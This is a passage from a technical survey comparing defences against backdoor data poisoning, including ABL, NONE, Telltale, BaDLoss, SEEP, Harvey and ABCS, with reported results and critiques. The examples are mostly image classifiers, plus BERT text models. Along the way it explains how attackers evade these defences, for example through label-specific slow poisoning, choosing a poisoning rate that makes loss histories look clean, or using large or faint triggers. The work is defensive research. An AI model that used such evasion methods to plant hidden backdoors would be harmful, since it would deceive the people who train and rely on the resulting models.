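With BadNets, the representations of the target class retained more information about their inputs than those of other classes, entirely because of the poisoned samples. When Liu and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate to 1%, or poisoned only 10% of the target class in the label-consistent attack, the target class was almost indistinguishable from the others on this measure. A defender who monitors whole classes could therefore miss a small attack.

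These results suggest that "learned first" describes BadNets and Blend better than it describes WaNet or the label-consistent attack. They do not directly show which samples ABL would isolate, because a sample's mutual information can differ from that of clean samples without its loss being lower.

Gao and colleagues measured loss and found two cases that contradict ABL's assumption. A universal backdoor on CIFAR-10 was consistent with it, since poisoned samples always had a lower loss than clean ones. But with a source-specific backdoor that used a simple white square, the two groups overlapped and the poisoned loss was often higher. With Narcissus, at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the poisoned loss was higher throughout training. They conclude that a low early loss is not a reliable sign of poison, and their own method discards the part of each loss trajectory before training converges.

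A source-specific backdoor is harder to learn because the trigger alone doesn't determine the label. The network must also recognise the source class, so it can't fully learn the backdoor before it has learned some of the ordinary task. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) used a similar idea to slow down learning in *Training with More Confidence*. In their label-specific attack, the trigger sends each original class to a different target class, so the network has to identify the original class first. They call this slow poisoning when the poisoning rate is also low. Li and colleagues had expected that an attacker might try to keep the loss high, but said it was unclear how to do so without manipulating training. The label-specific attack doesn't manipulate training, because it only changes the data.

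The table shows attack success rates after running ABL with its official code and default settings. A single-target attack is ordinary BadNets with one target class.

| Dataset and network | Single-target | Label-specific |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.7% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 100% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 100% | 77.7% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 93.9% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 95.8% | 80.2% |

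The label-specific attack defeats ABL on every network. Slow learning may be only part of the reason, because the attack also lacks the single target class that ABL relies on when it unlearns the backdoor from a few samples.

More surprisingly, ABL works against ordinary BadNets on ResNet-18 but fails completely on the other two networks, which have no residual connections. Wang, Ding and colleagues suggest that these networks have less capacity to learn the trigger quickly. Li and colleagues tested ABL only on residual networks, so they could not have seen this failure. *BackdoorBench* suggests that residual connections may amplify a network's response to triggers. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that BadNets samples stood out less in VGG16 than in ResNet-18. But ABL can work without residual connections, since it reduced attack success to 0.6% on a smaller VGG network trained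 on MNIST. Better settings might also help on the networks where it failed.

Some later methods, including *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, split the data repeatedly so that they don't depend on a single early division.

### Looking for neurons that behave linearly

Wang, Ding and colleagues propose a defence, NONE, that doesn't depend on how fast the network learns. It starts from the shape of the set of triggered inputs. If x is a clean image, t the trigger and m a mask that is 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere, the triggered image is

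x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Every triggered image has the same values under the mask. In an image of only three pixels, for example, a trigger that fixes the third one moves every input onto the same flat plane. A universal backdoor must assign that whole plane to the target class.

Wang, Ding and colleagues prove that a backdoor with a 100% success rate and no other triggers corresponds to exactly one such region. They call it a hyperplane, although it has fewer dimensions than a true hyperplane if the trigger covers more than one pixel. The argument applies to patches that overwrite pixels, but not to WaNet's warping or Blend's faint overlay, because images altered this way have no fixed pixel values in common.

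They then argue that networks produce these flat regions when neurons behave linearly. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input is always positive, ReLU never changes it, so the neuron only adds and multiplies. In a backdoored network, the neurons that carried the backdoor had mostly positive inputs when the trigger was present, but not when it was absent.

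NONE repeats four steps during training:

1. Train the network and record each neuron's values for every training sample.
2. Mark a neuron as compromised if its values are almost always on the positive side, with a threshold of 95%.
3. Split the values of each marked neuron into two groups, fit a normal distribution to the group that appears benign, and delete samples from the other group that lie far outside it.
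4. Reset the marked neurons to new starting weights and continue training.

Across 28 combinations of attack, dataset and network, NONE reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 1.9%, while ABL reduced it to 68.6%. In the five settings in the table above, attack success rates with NONE were between 0.8% and 4.9%, including for the label-specific attack. On CIFAR-10, NONE found at least 99% of the poisoned samples for BadNets and the label-consistent attack, and at least 98% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. Its results against BadNets changed little across poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%.

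NONE also reduces accuracy on clean data, by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but by 4.2 to 5.4 points on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. However, it offers some protection against natural backdoors, which are patterns in clean data that happen to work as triggers. On one network trained on clean CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of such patterns from 87.6% to 34.2%.

NONE can fail when the trigger is large. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, attack success after NONE was 1.1% for a 3×3 patch, 5.2% for 9×9, 32.3% for 15×15 and 99.8% for 20×20. Wang, Ding and colleagues consider large triggers impractical because people would notice them. That is true of a solid 20×20 patch, which covers 39% of the image, but a trigger like Blend's can cover the whole image and still be faint. Attack success with a watermark trigger was only 3.3% to 6.0% after NONE, so a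 large trigger does not always defeat it.

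## Reading the whole loss history of a sample

ABL uses each sample's loss at a single point in training, but even the same attack can produce different loss patterns in different training runs. In tests by Gao and colleagues, Narcissus samples had a higher loss than clean ones throughout, whereas *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that their loss was higher until epoch 10 and lower after that. Liu and colleagues also criticise ABL's analysis for concentrating on early training and ignoring differences between attacks. A more flexible approach is to compare the samples' whole loss trajectories and look for any that differ from the rest.

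### How Telltale works

Telltale, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs no trusted clean samples. It has five steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and record the loss of every sample after each epoch.
2. Discard the losses from before the network converged, meaning before its loss on validation data levelled off. Training continues past this point so that there are enough losses to analyse.
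3. Compress each remaining trajectory with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one value at a time and keeps a memory of earlier values. An encoder turns the trajectory into a list of numbers, and a decoder learns to rebuild the trajectory from that list. Telltale then uses only the encoder.
4. Apply a Fourier transform to the encoder's output and calculate the amplitude and phase of each component.
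5. Cluster the results with an algorithm called DBSCAN, and remove the samples that it separates from the clean ones.

In the main CIFAR-10 tests with dirty labels, training lasted 120 epochs and the second step kept the last 25 to 35.

DBSCAN groups points that have enough close neighbours and leaves isolated points ungrouped. Gao and colleagues required four points within a radius of 5. They chose DBSCAN because it can return a single cluster, as it should for a clean dataset. K-means, set to find two clusters, caught 97.1% of the samples in a poisoned dataset but also flagged 51.0% of a clean one.

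It is less clear how Telltale selects the samples to delete. Gao and colleagues describe poisoned samples as outliers, but their plots show them in a dense region of their own. DBSCAN would treat such a region as a second cluster, so the defender needs a rule for deciding which cluster is poisoned. They don't state one, though the smaller cluster is the obvious choice.

### What the Fourier transform can add

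A Fourier transform rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves with different frequencies. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is its timing. The table shows invented losses for three samples over four epochs, with the amplitude and phase of the wave that repeats every two epochs.

| Sample | Losses | Amplitude | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4 | π |
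| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | undefined |

All three samples have the same average loss. A and B fluctuate equally strongly but at opposite times, while C doesn't fluctuate at all.

Gao and colleagues argue that moving to frequencies makes poisoned and clean samples easier to separate. The transform can't do this by itself, because it preserves distances up to a constant factor. If x and y are two trajectories of N values, and X and Y are their transforms, then

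‖X − Y‖ = √N · ‖x − y‖

In the example, N is 4, so every distance doubles. A and B go from 0.4 apart to 0.8, and A and C from 0.2 to 0.4. DBSCAN would find the same clusters if the defender also doubled the radius.

Any gain must therefore come from splitting the result into amplitude and phase. Dropping the phase can only bring samples closer together, because two amplitudes never differ by more than the complex numbers they come from. This can help if it shrinks the distances within a group more than those between groups. In the example, the raw losses of A are closer to those of C than to those of B, but A and B have identical amplitudes, while A and C remain 0.4 apart.

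Phase, by contrast, is an angle in radians, so A and B now differ by 3.14, far more than any difference in amplitude. They would differ by just as much if their losses fluctuated by only 0.001. Many samples have a loss near zero after convergence, so their phases could depend on tiny fluctuations. Even so, Gao and colleagues found that adding phase helped. In their plots, amplitude alone separated most poisoned samples, and amplitude and phase together separated nearly all.

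One possible explanation is that the losses of poisoned samples fluctuate together. These samples share a trigger, so a weight update that weakens the network's response to the trigger raises all their losses in the same epoch. The waves in their loss histories would then have similar phases, while the losses of different kinds of clean samples would fluctuate at different times.

However, this explanation assumes that the transform acts on losses in time order, but Telltale applies it to the encoder's output. If that output is an ordinary list of learned features, the features have no natural order, so a "frequency" doesn't correspond to anything that repeats over epochs. The transform would then be just a fixed way of mixing the features before a non-linear step. It might still work well, but not for the reason Gao and colleagues give.

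They also tested what happens without some of the steps, using a universal backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison.

| Version of Telltale | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| With losses from all epochs | 90.2% | 2.13% |
| Without the encoder | 85.2% | 35.3% |
| Without the Fourier transform | 83.3% | 40.1% |
| Without the encoder or the transform | 68.5% | 47.1% |

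The last version is not much better than flagging half the dataset at random. The encoder and the transform both seem essential, but part of the drop may come from the clustering. Removing a step changes the scale of the data, and Gao and colleagues don't mention adjusting DBSCAN's radius to match. In an early test, their encoder produced 30 numbers per sample. The transform stretches distances between such lists by √30, or about 5.5, so a radius that suits the transformed data could be far too large without it. A fairer test would choose the best radius for each version and also compare the transform with other non-linear steps.

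Under the same early setting, the second step left 28 epochs for BadNets, so an encoder with 30 outputs would not shorten the trajectory. If Gao and colleagues kept that setting, the encoder must help in some way other than compression.

The evidence for discarding early epochs is more straightforward. Using losses from all epochs reduced detection of a source-specific backdoor from 97.3% to 89.0% and of Narcissus from 96.0% to 84.0%. False positives rose to between 2% and 4%, a much smaller increase than without the other steps.

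### Detection on images, sound, text and ages

Every trained network has a loss, whatever its data or task, so Telltale applies more widely than methods that look for two groups within a class. Gao and colleagues tested it on sound and text, and on a regression task, which has no classes to split.

| Data and attack | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
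| CIFAR-10, Blend | 1% | 99.8% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, invisible trigger that differs in each image | 1% | 97.2% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific patch | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| ImageNet with 1,000 classes, source-specific | 1% | 98.7% | 0.75% |
| Spoken commands, cough | 3% | 97.3% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits, burst of noise | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
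| Film reviews, misspelled word | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
| Questions sorted by type, added word | 1% | 95.4% | 0.38% |
| Age estimated from face photographs, white square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

The poisoning rate had little effect on detection in the range tested. For BadNets on a VGG16 network, detection rose from 98.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 99.5% at 5%, with false positives around 0.2% throughout. The method also worked on larger residual networks and on GTSRB, where some classes have nine times as many images as others.

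Narcissus used only 25 poisoned images, so a detection rate of 96.0% means Telltale found 24 of them. Gao and colleagues give 96.0% in the paper's text and their conference slides, but a chart in the paper gives 95.5%. A single run with 25 images can't produce 95.5%, so it may be an average over several runs. The abstract also reports a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% in every test, but the results for spoken digits and ImageNet contradict this.

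Gao and colleagues never retrain a network on the cleaned data, which is the main gap in their evidence. Telltale missed 67 of the 2,500 WaNet images. Gao and colleagues conclude that these have no backdoor effect because the network did not assign 40 of them to the target class, but it did assign the other 27. In the source-specific test, about 13 of 500 poisoned images remained. That is well below the 55 or so that kept TaCT working in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, so retraining might well have removed the backdoor.

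Detection rates are a poor substitute for retraining the model and measuring the attack's success rate. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing labels without altering the training images. They compared two ways of ranking suspect samples on four pairs of classes. On two of the pairs, the method with the better ranking left more than twice as high an attack success rate after retraining as the other method. Beyond a certain point, removing more poisoned samples no longer weakened the backdoor.

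### Telltale compared with ASSET and CT

Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with ASSET and CT, two methods from 2023 that change the training run to make poisoned samples stand out. Both methods need trusted clean samples. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, except in the last row, where there is nothing to detect.

| CIFAR-10 dataset | ASSET | CT | Telltale |
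|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% poison | 90.7% / 1.46% | 12.0% / 8.31% | 95.5% / 0.61% |
| Source-specific, 2% poison | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.35% | 97.6% / 0.45% |
| Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% poison | 65.3% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 4.90% | 95.3% / 1.97% |
| No poison | 37.0% | 6.6% | 1.2% |

Telltale has the best figures in every row. Its lead over CT is small except on Narcissus, where CT finds only three of the 25 poisoned images. ASSET detects Narcissus fairly well but flags more than a third of a clean dataset, which could lead an owner to accuse an innocent supplier of tampering.

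Telltale doesn't fully avoid that problem. On clean CIFAR-10, it flags about 620 images, a false positive rate of 1.24%. When the dataset contains 500 BadNets images, it flags about 584, of which 84 are clean. The owner therefore can't tell from the number of flagged images whether the dataset contains poison. In the WaNet test, the network misclassified more than half of the clean images that Telltale flagged, so unusual or mislabelled images probably account for many false alarms.

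The Adaptive-Blend row shows the paper's test of an adaptive attack. Telltale still finds 143 of the 150 poisoned images, but the attack was designed to fool methods that examine representations, and Telltale does not examine them. A better test would use an attacker who tries to give poisoned samples the same losses as clean ones after convergence.

### Measuring distance from known clean samples

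BaDLoss, by Alex and colleagues, compares loss trajectories more directly. The defender starts with 250 samples known to be clean, trains a network on the whole dataset for 30% of the usual number of epochs, and records every loss. Each sample's score is based on the average distance between its loss trajectory and the 50 closest clean ones. The defender deletes the 40% of samples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

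BaDLoss has no encoder or Fourier transform, and it uses the early epochs that Telltale discards. Both the early and later parts of the trajectory must therefore contain useful information. Early losses may be easier to use when the defender has clean reference samples, because those samples show how much ordinary losses vary at that stage.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Alex and colleagues report results after retraining. They tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, one at a time. BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate from 79.2% to 4.0%, and the rate for Narcissus from 75.6% to 0.7%. ABL left the average at 81.3%. BaDLoss also reduced average clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.1%, a large drop for a defence that an owner may apply to clean data.

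The results on GTSRB were much weaker. The average attack success rate fell from 74.4% to 32.7%, and a clean-label attack with faint stripes succeeded slightly more often after the defence than before it.

BaDLoss deletes so much because Alex and colleagues designed it for datasets that several attackers have poisoned at once. When all seven attacks were applied to CIFAR-10 together, about 8% of the images were poisoned, so at least four out of five deleted images were clean. Average attack success was 8.0% after BaDLoss and 63.4% across the eight other defences they tested. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 0.28% of the images poisoned, BaDLoss reduced average attack success from 88.6% to 15.6%.

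Alex and colleagues also point out a weakness that any method based on loss trajectories might share. In their tests, networks learned one kind of poisoned sample unusually slowly at low poisoning rates and unusually quickly at high ones. At some rate in between, the sample's trajectory could resemble that of a clean sample, so an attacker might evade detection by choosing that rate. An attacker could also optimise the trigger on a substitute network until the losses of poisoned samples match those of clean ones. Alex and colleagues consider this impractical because the several training runs it needs would take too much computation, but they did not test it.

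Besides losses, one can record how each sample changes the network's parameters during training. *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) does this to identify clean-label poison.

### From a few confident samples to the rest

*SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a defence for text models, combines training dynamics with representations. It uses the training record to pick a few samples that are very likely to be poisoned, called seeds, and then searches the representation space for similar samples. It needs neither clean data nor the poisoning rate.

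To find the seeds, the defender trains a language model on the suspect texts for E epochs. Let pₑ be the probability that the model gives to a text's label after epoch e. The text's score is

μ = (1/E) · Σ 1/(1 − pₑ)

where the sum runs over all epochs. The 1% of texts with the highest scores become seeds.

The score rises steeply as the probability approaches 1. Suppose a model trains for three epochs and gives one text probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The three terms are 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score is their average, 370. A second text with a probability of 0.99 in every epoch scores only 100, although its average probability is higher. SEEP therefore gives higher scores to texts whose probability gets very close to 1 at some point, even if the model learns them slightly later. For small losses, 1 − p is nearly equal to the loss, so the score is roughly the average of one divided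 by the loss.

He and colleagues tried average probabilities instead, on a dataset of film reviews poisoned by an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The seeds then included some clean texts, which led the search to more clean texts. The false positive rate rose from 5.7% to 46.2%, and the share of poisoned texts that SEEP missed rose from 9.5% to 37.4%.

In the second stage, SEEP uses the last hidden layer's representations to find the five nearest neighbours of each suspect text and adds them to the list of suspects. It then repeats the search from the longer list. SEEP also estimates how densely the seeds fill each part of the representation space, and stops when the newly added texts lie, on average, where this density is very low. The published algorithm adds each batch before checking its density, so it also flags the final batch, which is the most likely to contain clean texts.

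He and colleagues tested SEEP with BERT, a language model from 2018, on four datasets and four attacks. The attacks insert rare words, insert a fixed sentence, rewrite the text with an unusual sentence structure, or replace words with synonyms. The poisoning rate was 20%, which is very high. The table gives averages over the four attacks, and its last column shows how often a model trained on clean data gives triggered texts the target label by mistake.

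| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after SEEP | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 97.6% | 3.0% | 98.4% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 98.3% | 5.9% | 98.5% | 50.4% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 99.7% | 13.4% | 99.7% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Questions and answers | 99.5% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

Most of the 50.4% figure for tweets is ordinary error, since a clean model makes the same mistake 43.2% of the time. ABL left average attack success between 25.0% and 98.9% on these datasets. It almost eliminated some backdoors and had no effect on others. SEEP's results varied less, and its clean accuracy stayed close to that of the undefended model.

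The synonym attack was the hardest to remove. On news topics, SEEP missed only 0.6% of the 21,600 poisoned texts, but that left about 134 in the dataset. The attack still succeeded 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% on a clean model.

The same attack shows why SEEP needs its second stage. When He and colleagues deleted as many film reviews as SEEP does but chose them by score alone, the attack succeeded 95.6% of the time after retraining, compared with 29.4% for the full method. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attack success after SEEP was 26.3% on film reviews and 29.6% on questions and answers. Even 1% is more than 600 texts in each dataset, so these tests are weak evidence about attacks that use a few dozen. SEEP also always takes 1% of the data as seeds, so if less than 1% is poisoned, some seeds must be clean.

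The second stage also relies on poisoned texts being close together in the representations of a model that has learned the backdoor. Dey and Islam show how unreliable such representations can be for images. After FLIP had changed labels to make a network classify triggered dogs as cats, they checked whether each image's label agreed with those of its nearest neighbours. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.546 with the poisoned network's representations and 0.967 with those of DINOv2, a public image model trained without the labels.

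This result doesn't apply directly to SEEP, which measures how close samples are to seeds, not whether their labels agree. But FLIP's training images contain no trigger that could draw them together, so a neighbour search that starts from seeds could work poorly on them too. An outside model would not necessarily help SEEP, because a model that never learned the backdoor is less likely to place triggered texts close together.

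## Changing the training run to expose poisoned samples

Telltale, BaDLoss and SEEP look for differences between poisoned and clean samples in an ordinary training run. A defender who controls training can also change the run so that the network has to treat the two differently. ABL did this simply, by stopping the loss of clean samples from falling too far, and later methods go further.

### Using trusted images to expose the poison

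Confusion training (CT), by Qi and colleagues, needs a small set of trusted clean images. The defender gives these images random labels and trains a network on them together with the suspect data. The random labels disrupt the network's learning of ordinary image features, but the link between the trigger and the target label survives because the trusted images contain no trigger. The defender then looks for suspect samples that the network still assigns to their recorded labels. Most poisoned samples should meet this condition, while in a ten-class dataset about one in ten clean samples should meet it by chance.

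*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested CT on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. CT found at least 98.4% of the poisoned images for seven of eight attacks with a single target class, but none for the eighth, the label-consistent attack. It also found at most 15.5% for all-to-all attacks, label-specific attacks that move each image to the next class in the list. All-to-all backdoors depend on the network's ordinary knowledge, so disrupting that knowledge probably disrupts the backdoor too.

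ASSET also uses trusted images, but with their correct labels. It lowers the network's loss on the trusted images while raising its loss on the full dataset. These two effects roughly cancel out for clean samples that resemble the trusted images, but only the second acts on poisoned samples, so they end up with a high loss. Clean images unlike any in the trusted set would also end up with a high loss, which may be why ASSET flagged 37% of a clean dataset in Gao and colleagues' test.

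### Training a network to know the backdoor

Harvey, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, needs no trusted images. It trains a network to learn the backdoor well and the ordinary task badly, then uses that network to detect poisoned samples. The reasoning is that a backdoor is easier to learn than the ordinary task, so a network trained to specialise in the backdoor should make fewer mistakes than one trained to specialise in clean data.

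The method has five steps:

1. Train a network normally for 20 epochs. Treat the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspect and the other half as clean.
2. Start a new network, the reference model. Train it on the suspect samples for 10 epochs, using ABL's local gradient ascent with a threshold of 0.01. Then spend one epoch raising its loss on the supposedly clean samples that it still classifies correctly.
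3. Use the reference model to divide the whole dataset again. Take the half of the suspect part with the lowest loss as training data for the next round, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 20 rounds.
4. Use the reference model from the first round to recover clean samples from the final suspect part.
5. Train a new network on all the samples judged to be clean.

Each round can increase the share of poisoned images. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all of them are in the low-loss half, the share rises from 10% to 20% in the first step. Step 4 is necessary because the last reference model is so biased towards the target label that clean images of the target class also have a low loss. The first-round model is less biased and can still separate many of them from the poisoned images.

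Harvey divides the data with a loss called reverse cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the network gives to a sample's label, this loss is

L = C · (1 − p)

where C is a constant. The cut-off is C/2, so a sample is suspect if its label gets a probability above 50%. The paper sets C to −log 10⁻⁵, about 11.5, but gives the cut-off as 4.6, which would put the line at 60%.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* attributes much of Harvey's accuracy to this loss, but its evidence is weak. The ordinary loss, −log p, puts samples in the same order, because both losses fall as p rises, so only the cut-off differs. The test that replaced this loss with the ordinary one used a cut-off of 5.0, which makes a sample suspect if its label gets a probability above 0.7%. Clean accuracy on data poisoned with BadNets fell from 93.3% to 89.9%, probably because so many clean images were classed as suspect. A cut-off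 of log 2, or 0.69, would have divided the samples in the same way as C/2.

Harvey defended well against six attacks, most of them at a poisoning rate of 10%. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, no attack succeeded more than 1.2% of the time after the defence. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, the highest success rate was 0.5%, and average clean accuracy was the same as without a defence. However, to catch all 5,000 BadNets images in CIFAR-10, Harvey flagged about 9,000 images, more than 40% of which were clean.

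An attacker could try to interfere with Harvey by adding many copies of one clean image to the dataset, since a network also learns these quickly. In the paper's test, this made Harvey discard more clean data, and accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, but the backdoors succeeded at most 2.6% of the time.

### Keeping the samples that the network is unsure about

Harvey fails against some attacks that its first tests left out, including Adaptive-Blend, and its inventors have since tried a different approach. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) describes ABCS, which selects a coreset, a smaller set of samples that trains a network nearly as well as the full dataset, rather than trying to separate all the clean samples from all the poisoned ones. Poisoned samples are usually easy for a network to learn, and easy samples add little to a coreset.

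ABCS measures how unsure the network is about a sample by the entropy of its prediction:

H(x) = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c and the sum runs over all classes. With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, when the network is certain, to log 10, or 2.30, when every class is equally likely. A prediction that gives 99% to one class and shares the rest equally has an entropy of 0.08. One that is split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69.

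The entropy from a single epoch is unreliable. In tests with the Blend attack, coresets chosen from one epoch's values sometimes contained almost no poison, but more often contained a lot. The problem got worse late in training, when the network was sure about nearly everything. ABCS therefore rescales the entropies in each epoch to run from 0 to 1 and averages them over T epochs:

score(x) = (1/T) · Σ (Hₜ(x) − min Hₜ) / (max Hₜ − min Hₜ)

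The minimum and maximum are taken over all samples in epoch t. Without the rescaling, epochs with large entropies would dominate the average.

Unlike loss, entropy doesn't depend on the sample's label. Suppose a poisoned image of a stop sign is labelled as a speed limit sign, but the network still confidently classifies it as a stop sign. Its loss is high, so a method that looks for low losses would miss it. But its entropy is low, so ABCS would leave it out of the coreset.

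The full procedure has three phases. In the first, the defender trains a network for 10 epochs and averages the rescaled entropy of the samples that it classifies correctly. The number of samples above this average sets the size of the coreset. In the second phase, each of the next 40 epochs has three steps:

1. Train on the whole dataset.
2. Make the network less sure about samples whose entropy is above average.
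3. Calculate the entropy of every sample and add it to the running score.

The second step widens the gap between clean and poisoned samples. Zhao and Wressnegger call it unlearning. It trains the network towards softened labels on samples that are probably clean, rather than simply raising their loss. With C classes and a softening factor ε, the labelled class gets a target probability of 1 − ε + ε/C and each of the others gets ε/C. With ten classes and the paper's setting of ε = 0.9, the targets are 19% for the labelled class and 9% for each of the others. These targets have an entropy of 2.27, close to the maximum. A penalty on changes to the weights and a lower learning rate limit the damage to the rest of the network.

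In the final phase, the defender trains a new network on the samples with the highest scores.

Zhao and Wressnegger compared ABCS with Harvey and ABL at a poisoning rate of 5%. The table shows attack success after each defence, averaged over five runs, or three for Tiny-ImageNet. The low-frequency attack adds a smooth pattern designed to avoid the sharp edges that many triggers have.

| Dataset and attack | ABL | Harvey | ABCS |
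|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 60.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, low-frequency | 41.4% | 39.6% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 62.4% | 75.4% | 5.7% |
| GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | 0.2% | 96.7% | 7.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WaNet | 94.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, low-frequency | 0.0% | 79.3% | 0.2% |

Harvey's 39.6% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 51 percentage points, which suggests that the defence failed completely in two runs and worked in the other three. ABL achieved 0.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 61.4% to 38.6%. ABCS did not reduce average accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 94.4% both with and without the defence.

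Zhao and Wressnegger report that a score combining attack success and accuracy was above 97% in every Adaptive-Blend test on Tiny-ImageNet. Given how they define the score, attack success must have been below 6%.

Adaptive-Blend was the hardest attack for ABCS on CIFAR-10. The coreset held about 28,000 images, of which 0.54%, or roughly 150, were poisoned. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, 150 mislabelled images were enough for a success rate of 76.5%, but after ABCS the rate was 5.7%. The poisoned images that remained were those the network was least sure about, so they may have had the weakest triggers. But Zhao and Wressnegger started with many more poisoned images than Qi and colleagues did, and it is unclear whether ABCS would work as well against Qi and colleagues' 150. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 500 images, attack success after ABCS stayed below 5%, although slightly more poison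 got into the coreset.

ABCS also worked on networks without residual connections, where ABL had failed. On VGG11, attacks succeeded at most 9.0% of the time after the defence. Attackers did better when they gave half of the poisoned images random labels, which lowers the network's confidence on all of them. One such attack succeeded 30.0% of the time after ABCS, but the random labels also reduced its success without a defence from nearly 100% to 71.3%.

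### Giving the backdoor a branch of its own

ABCS and Harvey both try to keep poisoned samples out of the final training set, whereas *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* leaves them in. The defender adds a shallow side branch to the network, trains both branches on the full dataset, and then removes the side branch. The earlier experiment with two averaged branches showed that a shallow path learns backdoors first. But if left alone, the main branch eventually learns them too, so the defence has to keep what the two branches learn separate.

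Both branches share a final classifier. If P_main and P_side are their predictions, the network's output is

P = w_main · P_main + w_side · P_side

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the entropy H of each prediction:

w_main = H(P_main) / (H(P_main) + H(P_side))

The less certain branch therefore gets more weight. This helps because the side branch also learns some easy clean images early on, and the defender later removes that branch along with everything it has learned. Giving the main branch more weight on those images lets it learn them too.

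The same rule would let the main branch learn the poisoned images, so the training loss has four more terms to prevent this:

- The first pushes the two branches to represent each image differently.
- The second pushes their predictions apart.
- The third pushes each branch away from the average representation that the other branch gave to that class in the previous epoch.
- The fourth pulls the side branch towards its own previous average, so that it keeps what it has learned.

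On a poisoned image, once the side branch confidently predicts the target class, the main branch has to predict something else. In one example, the side branch gave the target class a probability of 99.999%, and the main branch gave almost 100% to a different class. Because the main branch's probability was even higher, nearly all the weight went to the side branch, whose prediction matched the label. Training then did not push the main branch to learn the trigger.

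In this example, the main branch also misclassified the image, though not as the target class. An attack success rate of 0% therefore doesn't mean that the network classifies triggered images correctly.

The decoy defence reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. On CIFAR-100, the defence reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 96.2% to 0.01%. The default poisoning rate was 10%.

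The results at 1% are also good but cover fewer cases. On CIFAR-10, attack success was close to zero in most tests, but clean accuracy was lower than usual with BadNets and Blend. The paper explains that a weak backdoor is harder to distinguish from easy clean patterns, so the side branch captures more of those patterns too. It omits two clean-label attacks at this rate because they were too weak to test.

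On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the paper tested BadNets on three vision transformers already trained on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack succeeded less than 0.2% of the time on the two smaller networks even without a defence, so only the largest network provides a meaningful test. On that network, the defence reduced attack success from 97.0% to 1.3% and hardly changed accuracy. The result is encouraging, but 1% of ImageNet is about 12,800 images, and prior training on the ordinary task makes the backdoor easier to keep separate.

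The defence is also sensitive to its settings. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with side branches of different sizes. The "Dynamic" attack uses a different trigger in each image.

| Side branch | BadNets | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.0% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Two blocks (default) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Two blocks, without attention | 0.0% | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| Three blocks | 0.0% | 80.4% | 65.2% |

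The attention layer helps the branch focus on small areas such as a trigger. A branch that is too small can't capture a complicated trigger, while one that is too large becomes so confident that the weighting rule shifts the poisoned images back to the main branch. For convolutional networks, the paper suggests giving the branch one block for each time the network halves the image's resolution, and this worked on several architectures. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to check whether the size is right. Removing any of the four extra loss terms made the defence fail against WaNet.

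### Backdoors that are not easy to learn

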